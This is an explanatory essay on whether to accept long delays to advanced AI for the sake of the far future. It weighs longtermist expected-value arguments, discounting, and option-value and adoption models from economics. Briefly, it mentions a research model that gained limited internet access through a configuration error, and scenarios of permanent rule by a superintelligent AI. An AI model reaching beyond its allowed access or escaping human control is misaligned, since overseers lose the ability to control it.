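# The case for and against extreme caution about advanced AI for the sake of the long-run future

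## What the dispute is about

Extreme caution about advanced artificial intelligence is the position that humanity should accept years or decades of delay, or a ban until developers can show that their systems are safe, to lower the chance of a disaster from which there is no recovery. The best-known argument for it is that nearly everything at stake lies in the far future, so even a small cut in the risk of losing that future is worth a long wait. Critics reply that people would die now because of the delay, that a long delay has dangers of its own, and that nobody can foresee the far future well enough to base the decision on it. The dispute is partly about moral philosophy and partly about forecasting, and people who agree on one often disagree on the other.

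### A launch that could wait

Suppose a developer has a very powerful AI system ready to launch. Launching it today carries a 20% chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses the chance of a good future. Otherwise the system works as hoped and brings large benefits, especially in medicine. Each year of waiting lets researchers make the system safer and cuts the remaining risk by a tenth, to 18% after one year, 16.2% after two, about 7% after ten and 2.4% after twenty. How long should the developer wait?

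The first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points, the tenth by less than 0.8 of a point, and the twentieth by less than 0.3. The risk never reaches zero, so someone who insists on zero will never launch. Anyone else has to decide when the harm from waiting another year outweighs the reduction in risk, and that harm depends heavily on whose lives one counts.

The example simplifies the real situation considerably by assuming that everybody knows the 20% and the yearly tenth. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, although every proposal to slow AI down relies on some guess about it. The example also leaves out rival developers and assumes a single launch day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also assumes a single launch day in *Optimal Timing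 for Superintelligence*, but concedes that there may instead be a long series of small advances and deployments. He expects that the basic trade-off would remain in that case.

### The terms

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds expert humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such a system could, for example, replace both a firm's tax lawyers and its research chemists with no loss of quality. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds expert humans. Usage varies, and Bostrom declines to define either "superintelligence" or the related term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) precisely, because his argument does not depend on the exact threshold. Gan models the approach to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a milestone he takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

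An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. A permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify even if it killed no one, but a plague that killed half of humanity would not if the survivors rebuilt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and meaningful human agency, and uses "extinction risk" only for the first. Separating them makes it harder to slip from the plausible claim that AI could do serious harm to the much stronger claim that it could end humanity or its prospects.

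The definition of catastrophe also affects what a percentage means. In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, while in Bostrom's simplest model everyone dies at once. Two people who both say "20%" may therefore mean different events, and for people alive today the difference between losing control and losing their lives could be very large. The 20% in the opening example covers extinction and permanent loss of potential combined.

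Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. A longtermist donor might pay for work against engineered pandemics before paying for malaria nets, because a bad enough pandemic would also prevent every later generation from existing. Strong longtermism makes the far future the main priority in our most important decisions. *Eigenism* (2026), a critical treatment, quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill as writing in 2019 that when we evaluate an action we can often, at least to begin with, ignore its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years.

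AI is part of this dispute because many longtermists regard it as the leading source of existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that doubts about the danger from AI would also weaken the broader case for longtermism and make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

Much of the debate depends on two views about the value of lives. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so a world of ten billion happy people is better than a world of five billion equally happy people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, who in this debate are mostly people who already exist. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, they have made nothing worse on this view, because there is nobody for whom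 it is worse.

Extinction is bad on both the person-affecting view and the total view, but the size of the loss differs greatly. The person-affecting view counts what roughly eight billion people would lose by dying early. The total view also counts the lives of everyone who would have come after them. Bostrom draws a similar contrast between the interests of existing people and an "impersonal" perspective that includes all possible future generations. He writes that individual death stands out from the first perspective, while existential risk becomes the central concern from the second.

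Longtermism and the total view often go together, but neither implies the other. Someone may care a great deal that people in the year 3000 live well without thinking it would be better if there were more of them.

### Expected value

Most of the arguments use expected value to weigh a risk against a sacrifice. Expected value is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying £50 has an expected value of £5. By this measure, it is a good buy at £4 and a bad one at £6, since a person who bought many such tickets would on average gain £1 on each at the lower price and lose £1 on each at the higher.

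Suppose a successful launch is worth 100 units and a catastrophe is worth nothing. Launching today has an expected value of 0.80 × 100 = 80. Launching in a year has an expected value of 0.82 × 100 = 82, minus the value lost by waiting. The developer should therefore wait the first year if doing so loses less than 2 units, and should repeat the comparison every year, as the gain from waiting shrinks. The developer should launch today if each year of waiting loses 3 units, wait seven years if it loses 1 unit, and wait 29 years if it loses 0.1 units.

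The arithmetic does not specify what the 100 units stand for. If they stand for a civilisation that might last millions of years, a one-year delay loses a tiny fraction of the total. If they stand for the remaining lives of people now alive, it loses a much larger fraction, because some of those people die each year. Two people can therefore accept the same probabilities and method and still recommend delays that differ by decades.

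The expected-value method itself has critics. An expected value is an average over many trials, but humanity would get only one, so some people want a wider margin of safety than the average alone would justify. The method also gives very small probabilities a lot of weight when the stakes are large enough. A one-in-a-million chance of helping a trillion people counts the same as helping a million people for certain. Some philosophers accept that result, while others take it as a sign that the method is unreliable at such extremes.

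### How much delay counts as caution

Nearly everyone in the dispute favours some caution, and the policies differ mainly in how much delay they would impose. Under the mildest, a developer releases a finished model only after evaluators have tested it for dangerous behaviour. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes this from pacing, the deliberate slowing of gains in AI capability, because a company that holds back one finished model can keep building the next.

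A short pause goes a step further: one company, or several, stop training more capable models for some weeks or months. Other proposals would slow development for longer without halting it. Gan describes four options that the AI Futures Project has put forward, with illustrative numbers:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, the most capable ones, with all computing power going to customers;
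- minimum shares of computing power, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leave little for making models more capable;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to do AI research;
- a ceiling on danger, such as a 1% existential risk per company per month, with outside assessors as judges.

Fear of being overtaken limits how long one country can keep up such measures by itself. On the estimates Gan uses, the closest rival would catch up in about a year if the leader stopped advancing. Delays longer than that probably need an international agreement. Eli Lifland (2026) argues for one in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows.

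Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most cautious position. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, but that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. So even their position may be about how long to wait rather than a refusal ever to build it.

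"Extreme" in "extreme caution" refers to how much delay a person would accept, which can differ from how dangerous they think AI is. Yudkowsky and Soares regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Bostrom mentions people who put the danger far lower, at perhaps one in ten, but would still impose an indefinite moratorium, nearly the same delay that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept. Conversely, a person who puts the risk at 50% but believes that waiting would not lower it might see no point in a pause.

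### Why the question is practical in late 2026

Leading developers have begun to make choices of this kind, though on a scale of weeks. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and resumed on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In the same month Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. He said that no incident prompted the decision, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).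 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own call for limits the same day, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by contrast, called being at the frontier "priority zero" in an interview summarised in Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

### Where the parties stand

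Two arguments support a long delay in launching advanced AI. The longtermist argument is that if trillions of people may live after us, a small reduction in the chance of losing them all outweighs almost anything lost by waiting. The other argument is that a launch may be impossible to undo, while people who wait can still launch later, when they know more. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and someone with no settled opinion about population ethics can still care about it.

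The arguments against extreme caution are more varied than the arguments for it. Bostrom argues that a long delay would harm people alive today, because many of them would die of age and disease before superintelligence could help them. Other critics accept that the far future takes priority but deny that delay serves it, since nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers would continue in the meantime. Philosophers who raise the problem of cluelessness say that we lack good grounds for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance, which would undercut far-future arguments for both delay and speed. Still others ask how anyone can act on behalf of future people without knowing who they will be or what they would want.

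Some critics question how dangerous advanced AI is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how optimists and pessimists about AI risk reason, records arguments that climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are more credible threats, that putting a probability on AI doom is mere speculation, and that advanced AI may be so far off that later generations will be better placed to act. It also records the pessimists' claim that humans evolved a tendency to discount future generations.

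People who take the danger seriously disagree in practice mainly about how long a slowdown should last and in what order its steps should come. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman favour building smarter systems while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would tie the limit to safeguards and human abilities rather than to fixed dates. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they would rather never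 build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

These positions differ on whose lives count, whether more time lowers the risk, and whether anyone can carry out a slowdown without making things worse. A person's view on whose lives count does not settle whether they favor a slowdown. Someone who holds the total view may oppose a long pause because other dangers seem to be growing, and someone who cares only about people alive today may want to wait a few years because a failed launch of advanced AI would kill those people too.

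## The case for caution from the size of the future

The longtermist case for going slowly compares losing the future with starting it late. It runs in steps:

1. The future could contain vastly more good lives than the present does.
2. A good life counts for as much in a million years as it does today.
3. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all of that future value.
4. A delay of years or decades would lose only a sliver of it.
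5. Taking more time over advanced AI lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe.
6. So anyone who counts future lives should accept the delay, for as long as the fall in risk is worth more than the sliver lost.

*The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) bases strong longtermism on little more than the possible size of the future population and the claim that an event's importance does not depend on when it happens. A case for delaying AI also needs the claims about catastrophe, delay and safety.

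The argument also needs some views about value, which the list leaves unstated. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead holds that it is important that people exist in the future, that each extra period of flourishing adds no less than the one before, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximise expected value even in a one-off gamble with high stakes and a low chance of success. Given these views, he concludes that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority, ahead of the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries. He stresses that this conclusion is highly sensitive to those views.

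### Astronomical waste

The best-known numbers come from *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), which is about technological development in general and does not single out AI. The paper starts from the observation that stars are burning through energy that nobody is there to use. A civilisation that could settle other star systems could use that energy to support people, so while settlement is delayed, people who might have lived do not.

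To estimate how many potential lives a delay would lose, Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each person lived about a century, a century of delay would lose 10²³ potential lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives, over a thousand times the number of people now alive.

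His larger estimate includes simulated people, whose minds would run on computers. He assumes that the energy of one star could drive 10⁴² computing operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, which comes to about 10²⁹ lives lost per second of delay. Bostrom also mentions a calculation of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but he does not rely on it because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the wasted energy. The exact figures do not matter to his argument as long as they are huge.

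The size of the future seems at first to be a reason to hurry. An inventor who brought space settlement forward by one second would make room for at least ten trillion lives, which hardly any charity could match. Bostrom grants that a utilitarian, someone who wants as much well-being as possible, might therefore consider faster technology the most urgent cause.

He then reverses the conclusion by considering the chance that settlement never happens. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years, be equally good in every year, and end on a fixed date, when the stars burn out. Delaying settlement by a year would lose a billionth of that future's value, while raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of it, as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose.

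In symbols, let *p* be the chance of survival without waiting, *T* the length of the future in years and *d* the delay. Launching now is worth *p* × *T*. Launching later, with one percentage point less risk, is worth (*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*). The two are equal when

*d* = 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01).

With a billion-year future and a 99% chance of survival, the break-even delay is 10 million years. With the 80% chance in the opening example, it is about 12.3 million years, because a delay loses value only if humanity survives. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years".

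The number of people cancels out of the formula, because a second of delay may lose ten trillion lives, but a catastrophe loses that many for every second of the next billion years. The enormous loss from delay that Bostrom describes in his opening pages therefore adds little to the case for speed. If a civilisation that started late also ended late, delay would lose even less.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) reaches a similar result by a different route. Entire galaxies pass out of our reach each year because the universe is expanding, but he estimates that this loses only about one part in five billion of humanity's potential per year, too little to call for "a grand strategy of haste". At that rate, reducing risk by one percentage point would justify waiting about 50 million years.

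Bostrom concludes that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He adds that people who care mainly about those already alive have reason to put more weight on speed.

### Maxipok

Bostrom later turned this conclusion into "maxipok", the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, which argues against maxipok, he offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern.

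Suppose a developer can launch this year with an 80% chance of an OK outcome or in ten years with a 93% chance. Someone following maxipok waits, without estimating what the ten years would have been worth. If both options gave a 93% chance, the rule would provide no reason to prefer either, even if one led to a much better world. The rule is therefore safe to use only if the differences between OK futures are small compared with the gap between an OK future and a catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* disputes that assumption.

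### What a catastrophe would take away

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the central comparison decades before anyone applied it to AI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes most people see the larger gap between peace and the war that kills 99%. They are right if the gap is measured in deaths. In a world of eight billion people, that war kills about 7.9 billion, and killing everyone adds only 80 million.

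Parfit thinks that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because killing everyone would also prevent all later human history. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If civilisation's whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

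He expects two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would also regard extinction as extremely bad, because the greatest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries.

That second group may find caution even easier to accept. Extinction would prevent a great achievement, while a delay would only postpone it, which loses almost nothing if the date of the achievement does not matter. The argument therefore does not require the total view, provided that something of great value lies mostly in the future.

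Person-affecting principles imply that it would be no worse if nobody lived after us. Parfit later called such principles "deeply mistaken", given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. But he also admitted that they are "not obviously mistaken", because we may doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one. This is a gap in the longtermist case that no number of future lives can fill, because someone who thinks that missing lives are no loss will think the same about 10²⁹ of them.

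Ord adds to Parfit's comparison an account of why the danger is high now. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions more, enough for millions of generations. But our power to destroy ourselves has grown much faster than our wisdom. Ord illustrates this with an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, an American warship dropped depth charges as warning shots near a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost radio contact, and its captain, who thought war might already have begun, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. The political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But the flotilla's commander happened to be aboard this one, and he refused.

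In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. He argues that humanity cannot handle such risks by trial and error because it gets no second chance, so its first priority should be to reach safety. The submarine story is good evidence that people have taken terrible risks and escaped by luck. It provides no estimate of the risk from AI, though Ord lists advanced AI among emerging technologies that may prove much more dangerous than nuclear war or climate change.

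### Whether distance in time matters

Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage each year, commonly 5% or 10%. Parfit has no quarrel with correcting sums of money for inflation. His objection is to discounting well-being or deaths. At 5% a year, he writes, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, and he calls that conclusion "outrageous". (Compound interest gives a ratio nearer 300 million at 400 years and passes a billion at about 425, which hardly helps the discounter.)

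He argues that people who defend discounting often have something other than time in mind, such as uncertainty. Radiation that escapes in 400 years may kill fewer people than radiation that escapes next year, because doctors may have found a cure by then. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but not to care less about each death that does happen. A fixed annual discount also misrepresents uncertainty, because predictions do not become less reliable by the same percentage each year.

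The argument for delay depends heavily on Parfit being right about this. If a life loses 1% of its value for each year it lies in the future, a year's delay reduces the value of the whole future by about 1%, however many people it holds. Reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about one year, compared with Bostrom's 10 million. At a discount rate of 5%, it justifies about ten weeks. Bostrom writes that his conclusion could accommodate some discounting, but a constant rate would have to be tiny to justify long delays. Even at 0.01% a year, a one-point reduction in risk justifies a delay of only about a century.

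### The comparison with malaria nets

A reader may accept that the far future matters and still doubt that anyone can do much about it. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the fullest reply. It defines "axiological" strong longtermism as a claim about which options are best in the most important decisions people face today. The claim is that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and that every such option brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts surprisingly late, perhaps a hundred years from now.

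They test the claim on a society deciding how to spend its money. Their benchmark for near-term good is bednets that protect people from malaria, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then ask whether $100 spent on the far future can do better.

Greaves and MacAskill respond to the objection that the effects of spending today will fade by pointing to "persistent states", conditions that the world tends to stay in for a very long time once it has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Other examples are permanent rule by a superintelligent AI, or by a dictator who used one to entrench his ideology, though the population in those worlds might be large. If an action today changes which of these states the world ends up in, its effect need not fade.

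They use three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The main estimate is 10²⁴. The low one, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that biological humans settle the solar system. The restricted one, 10¹⁴, is the total for ten billion lives per century on Earth over a million years, with no space settlement and no digital minds. The table shows how many lives, or the equivalent in value, they think $100 would save on average.

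| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria bednets, near-term benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Past asteroid detection | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from superintelligence | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

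On the main and low estimates, every far-future option beats bednets. On the restricted estimate, further asteroid work falls far short of bednets and pandemic preparedness falls slightly short. Work on superintelligence is then the only way of spending new money that still beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000.

That figure also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much AI safety work achieves. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, well below the 1% to 10% they report as typical expert judgement, and assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would reduce that risk by a hundredth. Together, these assumptions imply a cut in existential risk of 0.001 percentage points. If the money were 4,000 times less effective, the restricted case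 would only match bednets.

### How short a future would change the answer

Bostrom's estimates assume that people will settle a supercluster, which is open to doubt, but the case for delay would hold even with a far smaller population. If the population were a million times smaller at every moment, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 10 million years. A smaller population reduces the loss from delay and the loss from catastrophe in the same proportion, so the comparison depends only on how long the future lasts.

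That can also become much smaller. In the table, the "exchange rate" column gives the delay that is worth one percentage point of risk. The developer in the opening example cuts the remaining risk by a tenth with each year of waiting, and the last two columns give the wait with the highest expected value in that case.

| Length of the future | Exchange rate | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 2% |
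|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 160 years | 138 years |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 94 years | 73 years |
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 29 years | 7 years |
| 300 years | 3 years | 17 years | None |

Even with a billion years at stake, the best wait is 160 years, far less than 10 million. Waiting 10 million years would be justified only if it lowered the risk by at least one percentage point, and after 160 years the developer can lower it by only a tiny fraction of a point more.

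Even if the future lasts a thousand years rather than a billion, the argument still supports waiting 29 years when the risk starts at 20%. If the future lasts only 300 years, the argument is much weaker. Waiting 60 years would then be slightly worse than launching immediately, and if the risk starts at 2%, the developer should not wait at all. When the future is vast, the starting risk has little effect on how long to wait. Cutting it from 20% to 2% shortens the wait only from 160 years to 138. This helps explain why some longtermists who think the risk is fairly low still favour very long delays.

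The case for caution doesn't require confidence that the future will be long. Suppose you are 99% sure that humanity has only 300 years left whatever happens with AI, and you think there is a 1% chance that it has a billion. The expected length of the future is then about 10 million years. One percentage point of risk reduces that by about 100,000 years, while a 30-year delay reduces it by 30. Greaves and MacAskill make the same point about population, noting that being 50% sure there will be no future people only halves the expected number.

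The argument is this robust because a small chance of a huge future dominates the sum, and some people will count that against it. The estimates themselves are also disputed. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad starts from a later, smaller estimate by Bostrom, 10¹⁶ lives assuming no space settlement or software minds, and argues that calculations of this kind have inflated the value of reducing risk.

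### From a safer future to a slower launch

Even if the reasoning about value is right, it only supports reducing existential risk in general. Whether AI is the largest risk is a separate, factual question. If engineered pandemics were the greater danger and advanced AI were the best defence against them, someone who accepted Bostrom's 2003 argument in full might want AI sooner.

Whether delay makes AI safer is also a factual question. The figures from Greaves and MacAskill are for money spent on safety research and policy, and a developer can fund more safety research without delaying its launch. A delay helps only if people use the extra time to learn something that makes the launch safer. The table of waiting times is based on the assumptions that they do so at a steady rate for more than a century and that nothing else goes wrong in the meantime.

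The same arithmetic can count against waiting if a delay increases other risks. A ten-year pause loses one part in a hundred million of a billion-year future. If the pause also raised the chance of existential catastrophe by one in ten thousand, perhaps by making a war more likely, the expected loss from that added risk would be ten thousand times the loss from the delay itself. A longtermist should therefore judge a delay almost entirely by whether it raises or lowers the total risk.

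Some philosophers also question the move from what would be best to what we ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill argue that, on any plausible moral theory, far-future effects should also largely determine our duties. In *Staking Our Future*, Andreas Mogensen traces that step to what he calls the Stakes Principle: when enough is at stake, people's rights and their freedom to pursue their own projects count for so little that we should do whatever is best. He argues that there are strong grounds to reject this principle. Karri Heikkinen argues that Greaves and MacAskill also fail to rule out moral views on which many small benefits to different people do not simply add up. Someone with such a view could agree that a long delay would produce the best future and still object to imposing it on patients who will die waiting.

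A total ban needs still more argument. In the opening example, even a billion-year future justifies waiting only 160 years before the developer should launch. A ban that ends once developers show that their systems are safe could fit that reasoning, depending on how strict the test is. A permanent ban might not, because if humanity needs advanced AI to achieve most of its potential, never building it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

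## The case for caution from irreversible choices made in ignorance

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open. It gives a reason to delay launching advanced AI if a launch would be hard to undo and people would learn something by waiting. Calculating option value doesn't require an estimate of how many people will ever live, so this reason applies even to someone who sees no loss when possible people never come to exist, or who distrusts calculations involving 10²⁴ people.

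### A launch with a test

Take the same launch as before, with an 80% chance of 100 units and an expected value of 80 today. In the opening example each year of waiting made the system safer. Here waiting does nothing to the system, which is either sound or fatally flawed from the start, but it gives the developer time to run a test that shows which. If the system is sound, the developer launches late and gets 98. If it is flawed, the developer leaves it switched off and the world carries on without it, which is worth 60. Waiting is then worth

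0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 60 = 90.4,

so the developer should wait.

Now suppose the test reveals nothing. The developer will still launch after the wait, because an 80% chance of 98 is worth 78.4, which is more than 60. Launching at once would have been worth 1.6 units more. The option value is the difference between 90.4 and 78.4, or 12 units, and it comes entirely from the one case in five in which the developer ends up with 60 instead of zero.

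The result also depends on the launch being permanent. A developer who could launch, notice the flaw and return to the world worth 60 would have no reason to wait, even for a perfect test.

| Situation | Launch today | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Launch is permanent, waiting reveals any flaw | 80 | 90.4 |
| Launch is permanent, waiting reveals nothing | 80 | 78.4 |
| Developer can undo the launch, waiting reveals any flaw | 92 | 90.4 |
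| Developer can undo the launch, waiting reveals nothing | 92 | 90.4 |

The test can be quite poor and still be worth waiting for. If it never rejects a sound system, it only has to catch two of every 15 flawed systems for waiting to match launching today. Waiting for a test that catches every flawed system but also rejects a third of the sound ones yields 80.3, slightly more than launching today. With a perfect test, the loss from waiting could rise from 2 units to 15 before launching immediately became equally good.

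The argument depends on the proportions between these figures and not on the size of the future, since multiplying every figure by a million would change none of the answers. People will disagree about the proportions. Someone with a year to live, for example, might put the loss from waiting far above 15.

### From wild land to AI

Economists first worked out this reasoning for decisions about nature. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally involve some restriction of an activity whose environmental costs are uncertain and irreversible. The simplest version of their model appears in Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A government must decide whether to develop wild land now or preserve it, and will only later learn what the land is worth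 in each condition. Preserving the land lets the government choose the better use once it knows these values, whereas development can't be undone.

Let *P* be the later value of the land if preserved, *D* its later value if developed, and E the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Then

option value = E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*]).

The first term is the value of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the value of choosing now based on averages. Choosing with more knowledge is never worse on average, so option value is never negative. In the launch example, the two terms are 90.4 and 78.4. The proof does not assume that the government dislikes risk, so the argument also applies to people who only want the highest expected value.

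Option value has a definite size, and other considerations can outweigh it. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, illustrate this with a perennial wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected later benefit of developing the plant's habitat at $3.1 billion and of preserving it at $0.76 billion. The option value was $328 million, so even though development had about four times the expected later benefit, the government should have held off unless developing at once would bring at least that much more in the meantime than preserving.

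Fisher and Hanemann assume that what people learn doesn't depend on whether they develop the land, an assumption they call "very important". This is reasonable for a wild plant, since botanists discover its uses by studying it, not by ploughing up its habitat, but it is much less obviously true of AI.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy of many sectors, each of which can stay with an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be very harmful. The more capable it has become by then, the more damage it does, and some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes a future disaster less likely, whether or not anyone is using the technology.

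They prove that society should adopt such a technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly after an early period, both because a more capable technology would do more damage and because faster growth puts more of the benefit in later years, so a short delay matters less. Bostrom's comparison of a brief delay with a very long future has the same structure.

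Acemoglu and Lensman's example assumes a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes if it is coming at all, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. After 40 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 3%, and after 60 years to about 1%. Private firms would adopt sooner because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

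These results transfer only partly to existential catastrophe. The disaster in the model reduces output, but the economy survives it. In the numerical example, the loss is one to five times what a sector produces. If the possible damage is small, the result about growth reverses and a faster-improving technology should spread faster. The assumption about learning is a bigger problem. If the danger comes from launching a superintelligence, fifty years without a disaster before the first launch are little evidence that the launch will be safe.

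### Learning by using

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025), the economist Joshua Gans argues that people won't learn enough by waiting, because many harms from AI appear only when people use it. A laboratory test can show whether a drug is toxic because the drug works in much the same way outside the laboratory. But it can't show what years of access to a chatbot will do to students' motivation, or how a social media algorithm will change the behaviour of a whole society.

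Gans models this with two periods and makes the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equal to the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so society learns nothing if nobody adopts AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3. Full adoption in the first period loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.4 × 3), but it reveals whether AI is harmful. In the 60% of cases where AI is harmless, society gains another 1 in the second period. In the other cases, it withdraws AI and loses nothing more. Without discounting the second period, the expected total is +0.4, so society should adopt AI at once despite the expected loss in the first period.

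The calculation depends on society being able to withdraw. Gans finds that if adoption is permanent, someone who expects AI to be beneficial should adopt it more slowly than if there were nothing to learn. Someone moderately pessimistic may want to adopt a little to learn whether it is beneficial. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), he likewise recommends small experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. He would also fund research into several AI designs, so that a regulator who discovers a serious harm has an alternative.

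Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, where a society can recover from its mistakes. His argument also has some force for catastrophes if a developer can run a trial that is much safer than a full launch. In the launch example, suppose that waiting alone reveals nothing but a limited trial reveals any flaw. A trial of a flawed system might itself set off the catastrophe, but it is still better than an immediate full launch unless the chance of that is above about 87%. Whether a small trial would reveal the flaw is a harder question, since a system may behave well when it has little power and badly when it has a lot.

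Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build a trial of this kind into policy. A regulator either allows immediate release or requires a test in a restricted "sandbox", then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, this policy gives the best outcome for society, while taxes on harm do not, because regulators cannot observe what developers privately believe about the risks.

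In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm and its regulator learn about a technology both as it grows and as time passes. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the firm decides how far to scale it up but can never scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, either because it ignores some of the harm to others or because it would keep an outsized share of the gains.

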